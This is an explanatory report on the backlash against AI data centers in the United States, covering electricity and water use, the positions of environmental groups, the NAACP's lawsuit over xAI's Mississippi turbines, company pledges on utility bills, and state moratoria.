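The Washington Post published a figure that works out to 140 watt-hours for a 100-word email written by ChatGPT. The blogger hauntsaninja, in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, pointed out that this was 175 times higher than an estimate OpenAI had published for GPT-3 in 2020, when models were much less efficient. Journalists have made similar mistakes about agents. Fast Company Middle East reported Hausfather's 150 watt-hours as 150 kilowatt-hours, which would mean one prompt used as much electricity as an average home uses in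 five days.

Critics of the industry reply, with good reason, that outsiders have to guess because companies disclose so little. Of the companies whose figures Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had published per-query figures, and Mistral's covered emissions and water but not energy. No company has published measurements for its leading agents or video models, which are most likely to change the total. The figures for The Dalles became public only after the city went to court to keep them from a newspaper.

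Some people who correct exaggerated claims also want companies to disclose more. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley defends individual use of chatbots but supports the push for transparency about AI's energy use. The IEA has also asked technology companies for more systematic disclosure.

The US government doesn't collect these numbers either. Its surveys of electricity sales put data centers in the same broad categories as other businesses. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged the Energy Information Administration to require data centers to report their energy use. A bill before the Senate in November would direct the agency to measure it, according to Fortune.

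## What do environmental groups want from the AI industry?

Environmental groups in the United States disagree about whether companies should build new AI data centers. Food & Water Watch and Greenpeace USA want construction to stop until the government regulates it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) would let companies build if they pay for new clean power. Almost all of these groups' demands concern the buildings and their power supply rather than what AI models can do.

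### Two letters calling for a halt

In December 2025, more than 230 organizations asked Congress for a moratorium on approving and building data centers until "adequate regulations" are in place. Food & Water Watch, which also campaigns against fracking and other fossil fuel projects, organized the letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). It lists five harms, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

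- If the number of data centers triples in five years, they will use as much electricity as 30 million households. This is cautious, since Berkeley Lab's main projection for 2030 equals the use of about 62 million.
- Cooling the servers would take as much water as 18.5 million households use. This looks far too high. At the IEA's average rates, all the data centers in Berkeley Lab's 2030 projection would use about as much water on site as half a million families.
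- Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of data centers' electricity, which is close to the Harvard-led team's estimate.
- Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, "driven largely" by data centers. Watten and colleagues found the opposite for those years.
- AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. FedScoop's *Environmental groups to Congress* traces this forecast to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

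Only the last item is about AI itself. The letter also mentions "social instability and economic concentration" without giving details. It doesn't mention AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. FedScoop quotes Wenonah Hauter, who runs Food & Water Watch, calling the industry an "existential threat", but Hauter meant a threat to communities already struggling with utility costs. The subtitle of the press release, *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), mentions only energy, water and bills.

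A second letter, with more than 520 signers, followed in June 2026. The long excerpts in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* repeat the December letter almost word for word, including its brief mention of jobs, instability and concentration. The press release, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), describes the demand as a halt to new hyperscale data centers, but in the excerpts the signers call for a halt to all new data centers.

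The second letter's signers included groups well outside the environmental movement, such as the Center for Constitutional Rights and Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies. Food & Water Watch and its allies also launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share money, members and advice with state and local campaigns. Its organizing director, Emily Wurth, said the country should consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. Some members may therefore see a moratorium as a step toward a permanent ban.

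Others seem to want AI on better terms. In a March report, Food & Water Watch (2026) wrote that AI development must protect people and the environment and benefit everyone, not only the very rich. The climate group 350.org supports the federal moratorium bill too, but the message it asks supporters to send, *Tell Congress* (2026), is only about electricity costs and fossil fuels.

### Groups that would let companies build

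NRDC did not sign the December letter. Its report *At the Crossroads* treats AI as an economic opportunity that needs "guardrails", and asks states to manage the growth in electricity demand. NRDC's main principle is that developers should bring their own new carbon-free energy, either by paying its full cost or by pushing their utilities to buy it, so that a data center doesn't add pollution or raise other customers' costs.

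NRDC applied this principle to Duane Arnold, a closed nuclear plant in Iowa that NextEra Energy wants to restart. Google has agreed to buy the plant's power for 25 years to supply data centers. In March 2026, NRDC filed comments supporting the transfer of the plant's license to NextEra. NRDC's president, Manish Bapna, told Axios that the group had never before acted in support of an individual nuclear plant, according to *AI power demand cracks resistance to nuclear power* (2026). NRDC argued that coal and gas might otherwise supply some or all of the electricity. Coal generation in Iowa had already risen by 32 percent in a year.

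The support is limited. NRDC's *Rising Demand, Real Choices* says the group will take a final position only after a full safety review and still prefers wind, solar and batteries. Many groups at the other end of the movement would probably still reject the deal. The signers of the December letter include Nuclear Watch South and the Ohio Nuclear Free Network, which are unlikely to accept a reopened reactor as a solution.

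In November, Bapna's *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* described the backlash as a "two-tiered problem": people are frustrated with how companies build data centers, and they increasingly distrust what the data centers power. Bapna wants to tackle both together. This goes further than NRDC's work on energy, because clean electricity would solve only part of the first problem.

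In a statement for an international AI summit, more than 100 civil society groups demanded that AI systems stay within "planetary boundaries", the natural limits on things like warming. The privacy group EPIC published the statement.

The other large organizations are spread between the two ends:

- Greenpeace USA signed both letters, which puts it with the groups that want a halt.
- Public Citizen, a consumer group with a climate program, recommends that states and local governments consider temporary moratoria until baseline protections exist. It also suggests that they consider outright bans.
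- The Center for Biological Diversity did not sign the December letter. Its own report recommends judging permits by the public interest and requiring data centers to generate renewable power on site.
- The Sierra Club did not sign the December letter either. Its local chapters help residents fight particular projects, and it has been expanding its national campaign.

These differences matter less when Congress considers making construction easier. In October 2026, the Center for Biological Diversity and 184 other organizations opposed a permitting bill that they called a "back-door deal" for data centers and the fossil fuel projects that would power them, according to *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’* that the bill has sponsors in both parties.

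In November, Food & Water Watch promoted another letter, from more than 160 groups, which also opposed AI data centers on public lands (Gladstone, 2026, *160+ Groups to Congress*). Later that month NRDC, which accepts new data centers, also opposed the permitting legislation. *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* (2026) argues that voters had just asked Congress to slow down.

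### The gas turbines near Memphis

Environmental justice is the principle that poor and minority communities should not bear more than their share of pollution. Environmental justice groups are prominent in the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Their best-known fight with an AI company is over xAI's gas turbines in and around Memphis. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is now part of SpaceX.

The first dispute was over turbines in Memphis. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, challenged them before the county's air pollution board. The board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot in December 2025, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline. By then, xAI was running more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2.

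In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its trailer-mounted gas turbines in Southaven needed no air permits because they were mobile and each would stay for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI had at least 27 of these turbines by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) describes both sides' arguments.

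The NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution rules in court. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, estimates in *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. This figure is for potential rather than measured emissions. Emissions at that level would probably make the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in the Memphis area, where the air already fails national smog standards.

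In May, the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to stop xAI's unpermitted pollution. *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* accuses the company of adding turbines instead of fixing the violations.

In June, the Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI, arguing that enforcing the law is the government's job and that national security was at stake. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it alone (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

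On October 30, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, that the state regulator's view does not bind the court, and that the NAACP has the right to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). The court has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or install controls.

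Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines at the same site in March, a few weeks after hundreds of people attended a hearing about them. xAI expects to finish the permanent plant in early 2027 and use the trailers until then, according to Our Tupelo. Governor Tate Reeves argues that shutting the turbines down now would badly disrupt Mississippi's economy, and points to xAI's planned $20 billion investment there.

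An order against the temporary turbines could interrupt Colossus 2's power for some months. But once the permanent plant is running, an NAACP victory would be more likely to bring penalties and cleaner air than to close the data center. Cleaner air would still matter a lot to people with asthma in Southaven.

### The AI Now Institute's toolkit

The AI Now Institute's policy toolkit lists measures local campaigns can ask for, from zoning permits to limits on water use. One would require data centers to buy renewable energy around the clock, from new sources that can deliver power to the local grid. A company could not comply by paying for a distant solar farm that already exists, or by buying extra solar power at noon to offset gas power used at midnight.

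Other parts of the toolkit are for states and Congress. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that no town can solve these problems alone, since bills can rise across a whole utility's territory and developers can relocate. The institute therefore wants a time-limited national moratorium, during which states and towns could pass regulations. It also wants any federal law to leave them free to set stricter rules. As an example, it cites Indigenous groups that have called for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands.

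The institute's larger target is the market power of the biggest technology companies. In slides for a webinar on fighting data centers, Finn (2026), who works there, argues that these companies have "rigged" the AI market by controlling inputs such as chips and data centers, making AI the default in products people already use, and negotiating subsidies and cheap electricity in private.

On this view, a town that refuses a tax break also slightly reduces the company's advantage over its competitors. The argument gives people in distant towns a common opponent, even if one town cares about noise and another about its aquifer. But a refusal may achieve less than the argument suggests, because a company with enough money can often get a similar deal elsewhere. A moratorium might help the largest companies at first, since they already own the most data centers and new competitors would struggle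 to build any.

### What the issue has done for green groups

Data centers became a national issue when the climate movement was doing badly. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed at the end of 2025. Its former campaigns director, Saul Levin, turned to data centers. He had already started a group chat for organizers, which now has about 350 members (Yoder, 2026, *Climate activists take on a new foe*).

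The Sierra Club, NRDC, Earthjustice and Food & Water Watch have all expanded their campaigns. Colman (2026) reports in *‘A better way to be relevant’* that the issue could bring in new money from progressive donors, who have supported environmental causes less than they did in Trump's first term. Jane Kleeb, who organized landowners against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, told Colman that it is easier to mobilize communities to block something than to build something.

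The groups are using the issue to raise money. In November, a banner on Food & Water Watch's website asked for donations to support its "fight against data centers". But there is little public evidence so far of a surge in donations or membership. Some supporters think donors have been slow, and one opinion article on Common Dreams has the headline "Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement".

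This gives national groups a reason to keep attention on the issue, and perhaps to prefer dramatic claims like the one about 18.5 million households' water. Food & Water Watch repeats that figure in its online form for messages to Congress.

### Are the campaigns paid for or foreign?

Supporters of the industry have answered the campaigns by questioning who is behind them. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) mentions recent reports that blame "foreign adversaries" and the Chinese Communist Party for the opposition, and calls the claims laughable. It argues that people who face higher bills and a data center next door don't need anyone to tell them what is wrong. This argument is about motives, not financial records, so it can't rule out foreign money in a particular group or foreign accounts that spread posts online.

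The polls and November's local votes are harder to attribute to foreign influence. A foreign government could amplify opposition on that scale, but it is very unlikely to have created it. Small groups of neighbors with petitions would also be an odd choice for a government with a large secret budget to fund.

National organizations openly pay for some of the opposition. The Stop Data Centers Coalition exists partly to give local campaigns more resources. One member, Citizens Action Coalition, has worked with Indiana communities to stop at least a dozen proposed data centers, according to Food & Water Watch. The AI Now Institute also supports local organizers, and Finn says it takes no money from corporate donors. Professional help can make residents more effective, but they still have to persuade their neighbors and council.

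## Can AI companies meet these complaints without slowing down?

AI companies could settle most complaints about bills, water and secrecy for a small part of what they already spend, and some remedies would help them build faster. Cleaner power is harder because nuclear and geothermal plants, which can run day and night, take years to open. Payments are unlikely to satisfy people who object to what a data center is for.

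### Do clean power deals add clean power?

Technology companies buy most of their clean power through power purchase agreements, contracts for a plant's output that usually last 10 to 25 years. The plant normally feeds the public grid, and the data center still draws power from its local grid. Many of these contracts are purely financial. Suppose the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour. When the market price is $40, the company pays the plant's owner the $10 difference, and when it is $60, the owner pays the company $10. The owner can count on $50 either way, which makes it much easier to borrow the money to build the plant.

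A power contract adds supply only if the plant would not open, or would close, without it. Amazon's 2025 agreement to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably adds little, because the plant has run since the 1980s. Amazon can report using clean electricity, but the customers who used that power before need a replacement, which may come from gas.

Restarting a closed reactor adds supply. Three US reactors are being restarted: Palisades in Michigan; Duane Arnold in Iowa, which has the contract with Google; and Crane in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, whose power Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy for 20 years. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts their combined capacity at 2.25 GW. That title is premature, because The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity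 demand* (2026) noted in October that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it.

Crane is at least on schedule. Federal regulators said in July that it should be generating power by the middle of 2027 (The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026)), and in September they finished an environmental review that found no significant impact (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026)). Crane also needed grid capacity, and its owner, Constellation, won approval to transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026)). If that plant closes, the region will gain much less than Crane's full output.

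Geothermal power has delivered very little so far. Fervo's pilot plant in Nevada has supplied the grid that serves Google's data centers there since 2023, but it produces only about 3.5 MW. Google then agreed with the local utility on another project of 115 MW, and in 2024 it expected this to take about six years. The 115 MW is about a ninth of what the computers at Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana can draw.

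Wind and solar contracts have delivered far more because the plants are quick to build. Since 2017, Google has bought enough renewable electricity each year to match its total use. But the supply doesn't match its use in every hour, so its data centers still use some power from fossil fuels.

The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030, about 7 to 12 times the combined capacity of the three reactors. Developers can install gas turbines in months, and the turbines may limit the rise in other customers' bills, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas. But neighbors would breathe the exhaust, so the cheapest way to address complaints about bills would worsen complaints about air pollution.

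Requiring each data center to have its own new clean power supply running before it opens would slow AI companies the most. The delay might be short where solar power and batteries were enough, but several years where a company had to wait for a nuclear reactor.

### What have companies promised about bills?

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists five commitments:

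- Build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers, and pay its full cost.
- Pay for all the new lines and grid upgrades that serving them requires.
- Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity.
- Hire locally and train workers.
- Work with grid operators and, where possible, make backup generators available in a shortage.

The first commitment doesn't require the new supply to be clean. Still, a company that kept the first three would address the two main ways data centers raise household bills: they make power scarcer and leave others to pay for equipment.

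Nothing forces a company to keep these pledges. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) uses the word "guarantee", but it describes the negotiations over rates as voluntary and sets no penalty. At the signing, President Trump said the companies needed "some PR help." Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* reports that people in the industry expected the pledge to change little about what the companies were already doing.

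In July, Trump added 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, to the pledge (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). The White House now counts more than 300 organizations and presents the longer list as an answer to people who doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge. But more signatories don't make the pledge binding, and governors don't change retail rates by signing it, since state commissions set most of those rates.

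Several companies have also made their own promises. Microsoft was among the first, promising in January that its data centers won't increase local electricity prices (Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026)). It is asking utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover its full costs (Techzine's *Microsoft plan aims to protect energy and water in data center rollout*). Amazon promised in October that its data centers would not drive up local bills and that it would publish yearly figures on its energy and water use (AFP's *Amazon vows $1 bn for data center towns, decries 'myths'* (2026)).

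Anthropic, which is not on the White House's list of signers, has gone further in one respect. In *Covering electricity price increases*, it promises to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need. Where new supply isn't yet running, it also promises to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises the price of power, and to cover that amount. This would cover increases in the capacity price, which a large-load tariff usually doesn't. The promise applies to data centers that Anthropic develops for its own use, alone or with partners. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, the company is only "exploring" what to do.

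### Are the promises binding, and have companies kept them?

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, found that only parts of the White House pledge had become law or regulation, and only in some states. Virginia has one of the stricter rules. Customers that need 25 MW or more must sign contracts for at least 14 years and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution they reserve and 60 percent of the generation, even if they use less. Under the pledge, they would pay for all of it.

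A proposal in Pennsylvania may give companies a stronger incentive. Governor Shapiro wants to limit the state's sales tax exemption to data centers that meet certain standards, including paying for the new power generation they need. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the exemption should be worth more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so companies would have a good reason to comply.

The R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump's AI ratepayer protection* argues that companies can't easily bring their own power in states whose laws give businesses no choice of electricity supplier. The House passed a ratepayer protection bill on September 16, but analysts expected it mostly to reinforce what states were already doing and doubted that the Senate would pass it before the midterms, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit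 data center cost shifts*.

It is too early to say whether companies have kept the promise to add new power. PJM's latest auction attracted very little new supply, but a company that made a promise in March could not have built a plant by the end of the year.

There is already reason to doubt the promise to pay for grid upgrades. In October, three Democratic senators finished a nearly year-long inquiry into data centers' electricity costs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved* (2026) reports that they found companies accept paying for equipment that serves only their own sites, but oppose rules that would make them pay the full cost of the wider upgrades their sites trigger. The pledge explicitly covers those upgrades. Companies may object to how a regulator would calculate their share, but it is hard to see why they would oppose a rule that only required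 what they had promised.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford to cover the grid charges attributed to data centers. PJM's market monitor puts data centers' share of capacity charges at $29.4 billion over four years, or about $7.4 billion a year. The four companies expect to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone (Levy and Huamani, 2026, *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*). Paying a full year's charges, including the part that other companies' data centers cause, would take about 1.2 percent of that budget.

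### How using less power for a few hours helps

Utilities build enough power plants and lines to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of the system sits idle the rest of the time. A data center can use that existing capacity if it agrees to cut its power use during the peak. Otherwise it adds to the peak, and the grid has to grow before the data center can connect.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the 22 largest US grid regions could serve on this basis, using how far demand in each region usually falls below its historical peak. The existing system could serve about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year. That equals switching off completely for 22 hours, but the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours, lasting a little under two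 hours each on average.

By comparison, Anthropic expects the whole US AI industry to need at least 50 GW over the next several years. But the Duke estimate is a rough upper limit because it leaves out bottlenecks on individual power lines, which can keep a region's spare generation from reaching a particular site.

Data centers can reduce their power use by pausing a training run and resuming it from a saved copy, delaying work that isn't urgent, or sending users' requests to another region. In May 2025, the company Emerald AI tested this on 256 chips at a data center in Phoenix and cut their power use by 25 percent for three hours while keeping the most important work running. The test showed that the method works, but 256 chips would fill only about four of Nvidia's current racks, so it didn't show that a gigawatt campus can do the same. In August 2025, Google signed agreements with two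 utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its AI work when the grid is strained. Anthropic is also investing in systems that cut power use at peak times.

A data center can instead leave its computers running and switch to its own generators. The White House pledge encourages something similar during a power shortage. Most backup generators burn diesel, so they would add pollution to the surrounding neighborhood on the hottest days, when the air is often already bad. Amazon has promised cleaner backup generators, which would help somewhat.

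Giving up a quarter of a percent of a year's computing would hardly slow an AI company, and connecting to the grid years earlier would speed it up a great deal. Flexible data centers are therefore a good outcome for people who worry only about strain on the grid, but not for those who hope a power shortage will hold AI back.

### What it takes to stop using so much water

A closed-loop cooling system, like the one Microsoft describes at Fairwater, has to release its heat somehow. If it uses a cooling tower, the site still evaporates water, because only part of the system is closed. Air cooling avoids that evaporation but uses more electricity.

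Dry cooling usually saves water overall, even though it uses more electricity. By the IEA's averages, a 100 MW data center consumes 190,000 gallons of water a day on site, and generating its electricity consumes another 340,000 at power plants. If dry cooling eliminated the on-site use but raised the data center's electricity use by 10 percent, power plants would consume an extra 34,000 gallons a day, and the total would still fall by 156,000. Electricity use would have to rise by 56 percent to cancel the saving.

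The extra 10 MW would cost about $10 million a year at PJM's average wholesale cost in the first half of 2026. That is very little for a site full of AI chips, so water is among the easiest complaints to meet. But 10 MW is as much power as about 8,000 households use, and drawing it adds to the strain on the grid and, if it comes from gas, to pollution.

Some companies also pay for public water projects. In Iowa, Microsoft helped fund a municipal water tower and a system for storing water in an aquifer, according to its *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026). Such projects help most when they serve the same water supply the data center uses.

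### Why more efficient AI can use more electricity

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

If people kept asking AI for the same things, it would soon use hardly any electricity. But when something gets cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in which more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

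Whether total energy use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to efficiency gains. If the energy needed for each task falls by a factor of *k* and the number of tasks grows by a factor of *k* to the power *e*, total energy use changes by a factor of *k* to the power (*e* − 1). It therefore rises if *e* is more than 1 and falls if *e* is less than 1. With a 13-fold improvement in efficiency, an *e* of 0.8 would cut energy use by 40 percent, and an *e* of 1.2 would raise it by 67 percent.

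So far, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. If the energy used per task fell as fast as the cost, people must have done about 20 times as many tasks, which implies an *e* of about 1.16. The real growth was probably smaller, because part of the fall in cost came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins rather than lower energy use. Growth on that scale is still plausible, since Google reported that its services processed about 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier.

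Cheaper AI also creates new uses. Few people would have paid for an agent that calls a model thousands of times when each call was expensive. New uses could eventually run out, but nothing in current projections suggests that this will happen by 2030. Efficiency therefore addresses worries about a single prompt much better than worries about the total. It also isn't a concession by the companies, because it lets them do more with every megawatt.

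### Has an offer changed a community's mind?

In the fall of 2026, three companies offered much more money to the places that host their data centers. Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years, Google $1 billion by the end of 2027, and Meta $1 billion with no published timetable. The pledges total about half a percent of what the four largest companies are spending on capital projects in one year, and the three companies will pay them over several years.

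Individual offers can be even smaller relative to the projects. In northwest Louisiana, Amazon had given nearly $500,000 in community grants alongside $18 billion of planned investment, or less than $1 in grants for every $30,000 of planned investment, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County* mentions $3 million for emergency dispatch and more than $1 million for a gathering space at the county fairgrounds. Taxes are normally worth more to a town than grants, so Google's promise to pay full property tax at all its new campuses may matter more than its $1 billion fund.

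Companies could offer far more. In the UVA National Security Institute's survey, the median person who didn't support a local data center wanted a one-time rebate of $10,000 per resident. For a town of 10,000 people, that would be $100 million, or 0.6 percent of the $17 billion that Google plans to spend on a new campus in Georgia (Google's *We’re announcing new energy, infrastructure, and community investments in Columbia County, Georgia* (2026)). Trump has urged companies to pay such a "dividend". The current funds instead support schools, job training and community projects.

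Hermantown, Minnesota, is the closest case to a community changing its mind. Google scaled down its project there and dropped its request for an $80 million tax break, and the city council unanimously approved the project on October 30. The concessions may have helped persuade the council, but opposition continued. Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote* reports that the vote followed hours of public opposition and at least two postponed meetings, and that the project still faces lawsuits.

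Other opponents have been scornful. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group against a possible Amazon-backed project in Pennsylvania, told Levy and Huamani that the company's commitments were "propaganda". Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two prospective Google sites in Minnesota, said that Google was doing more public relations but not disclosing more of the critical details.

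The wider public hasn't been persuaded either. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. The three $1 billion offers were only weeks old when voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local measures, so those votes were an early test of the offers. But people had been hearing promises about their bills since January.

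### Which complaints can companies buy off?

Companies have worked hardest to answer complaints about bills, yet only 15 percent of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned bills. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore doubt that solving the problem would turn opposition into support. ARI's poll was more encouraging for the industry, since most people would let a project go ahead on certain conditions, but the question asked them to imagine that the company would meet those conditions. In a real dispute, people have to decide whether to believe the company, often after learning that it hid its name behind a developer.

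Secrecy is therefore worth fixing first, and doing so would require almost nothing of the companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google say they have stopped asking government officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Meta is reviewing its use of them. Binding rates would help in the same way, because residents wouldn't have to trust anyone's good intentions.

| Complaint | What would remove it | Would AI development slow? |
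|---|---|---|
| Higher bills | Binding rules that make data centers pay for new supply, grid upgrades and their effect on prices | Very little, if the new supply can be gas |
| Strain on the grid | Cutting power use at peak times | No, it could speed up |
| Water use | Cooling that evaporates almost none | No |
| Secrecy and tax breaks | Open negotiations and full taxes | No |
| Noise | Quieter equipment and more distance from homes | Slightly |
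| Air pollution and climate | New clean power before the site opens | Yes, possibly by years |
| Loss of farmland or open country | Building somewhere else | Only by the time it takes to move |
| Dislike or fear of AI | Less AI, or AI under much stricter control | Yes |

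## What would a state or national moratorium do?

State moratoria hold up new data centers for a year or so while officials write rules on utility bills, water and power. The national moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed would halt work on every AI data center in the country, even half-built ones, until Congress passed laws on AI itself. It has almost no chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president. Several states will probably try a pause in 2027, but a governor can end one quickly, as Texas's governor did in November.

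### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium. In 2026, its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped data center permits until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers had not exempted one project with strong local support, according to Brookings. Any statewide moratorium can block a data center that local residents want.

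In New York, advocates asked for a three-year ban, and the legislature settled on one year, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). The bill would also set permanent rules requiring data centers to eventually get most of their power from renewable sources and their owners to pay for projects that benefit the host community.

Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a moratorium without waiting for the bill. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reports that she ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" in May, issued the order in July and had made it central to her reelection campaign by October. She said the size of the 30 projects then seeking approval had helped change her mind.

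Hochul's pause covers only state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more, and gives regulators up to a year to work out standards. Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) calls it a construction ban. That is probably too strong, since projects that already have their permits or are smaller than 50 MW could presumably go ahead.

The legislature's bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 2, when supporters rallied for it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). Because the order already provides a pause, her signature would matter mostly for the permanent rules.

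In September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas broadened his pause on grid connections by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted that he would probably lift it the day after the election. Abbott lost, and on November 13, ten days after the election, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. Hinojosa has promised a new pause when she takes office in January, so developers have about two months to get permits.

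### Which new governors have promised pauses?

Newly elected governors in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico promised to stop or pause data center construction, and the winners in New York and Oregon pledged to prolong existing pauses. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting to Hit Pause*, compiled this list three days after the election. The three largest states for planned projects among them are probably these, with capacity figures from the market intelligence company Cleanview:

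| State | What the winner promised | Planned capacity | Who controls the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa: no new approvals until the legislature passes protections | 88.4 GW | Republicans hold the senate, 19 to 12 |
| Ohio | Amy Acton: a pause until developers pay all their utility costs, use union labor and meet environmental standards | 21.9 GW | Republicans hold both chambers |
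| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms: a temporary pause on new construction while the state studies its effects | 20.2 GW | Democrats appear to have won the house |

In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas 2026), Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Together they have 158.6 GW of planned data center capacity, 41 percent of the US total. Two of the nine are probably Alaska and Kansas, where candidates who wanted a moratorium were leading when Stock and Thornton wrote, but the races had not been called.

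More than half of the 158.6 GW is in Texas, so a lot depends on what Hinojosa can get through a Republican senate. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years. If it passes nothing by early June, Hinojosa will have to call a special session, drop the pause or keep it in place for much longer than most people expect.

Thomas expects pauses rather than bans, and expects most of the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide not to be affected. Developers could also move projects elsewhere. Another 69.2 GW is in states where the winner wants to change tax breaks or other rules without a pause, and the rest of the country has nearly 160 GW. That is almost three times what companies are building now, although many of these projects are speculative.

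The conditions for ending a state pause mostly concern the data centers themselves. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists Hinojosa's conditions: union labor, no nondisclosure agreements, no subsidies, proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water, and a say for local people. A company could meet all of these conditions without any limit on the AI models it trains.

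State legislatures had begun to turn against the industry before the election. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 32 percent of the data center bills in a 2025 review offered new or larger incentives, compared with 11 percent in 2026 sessions. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, but one person's sorting is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

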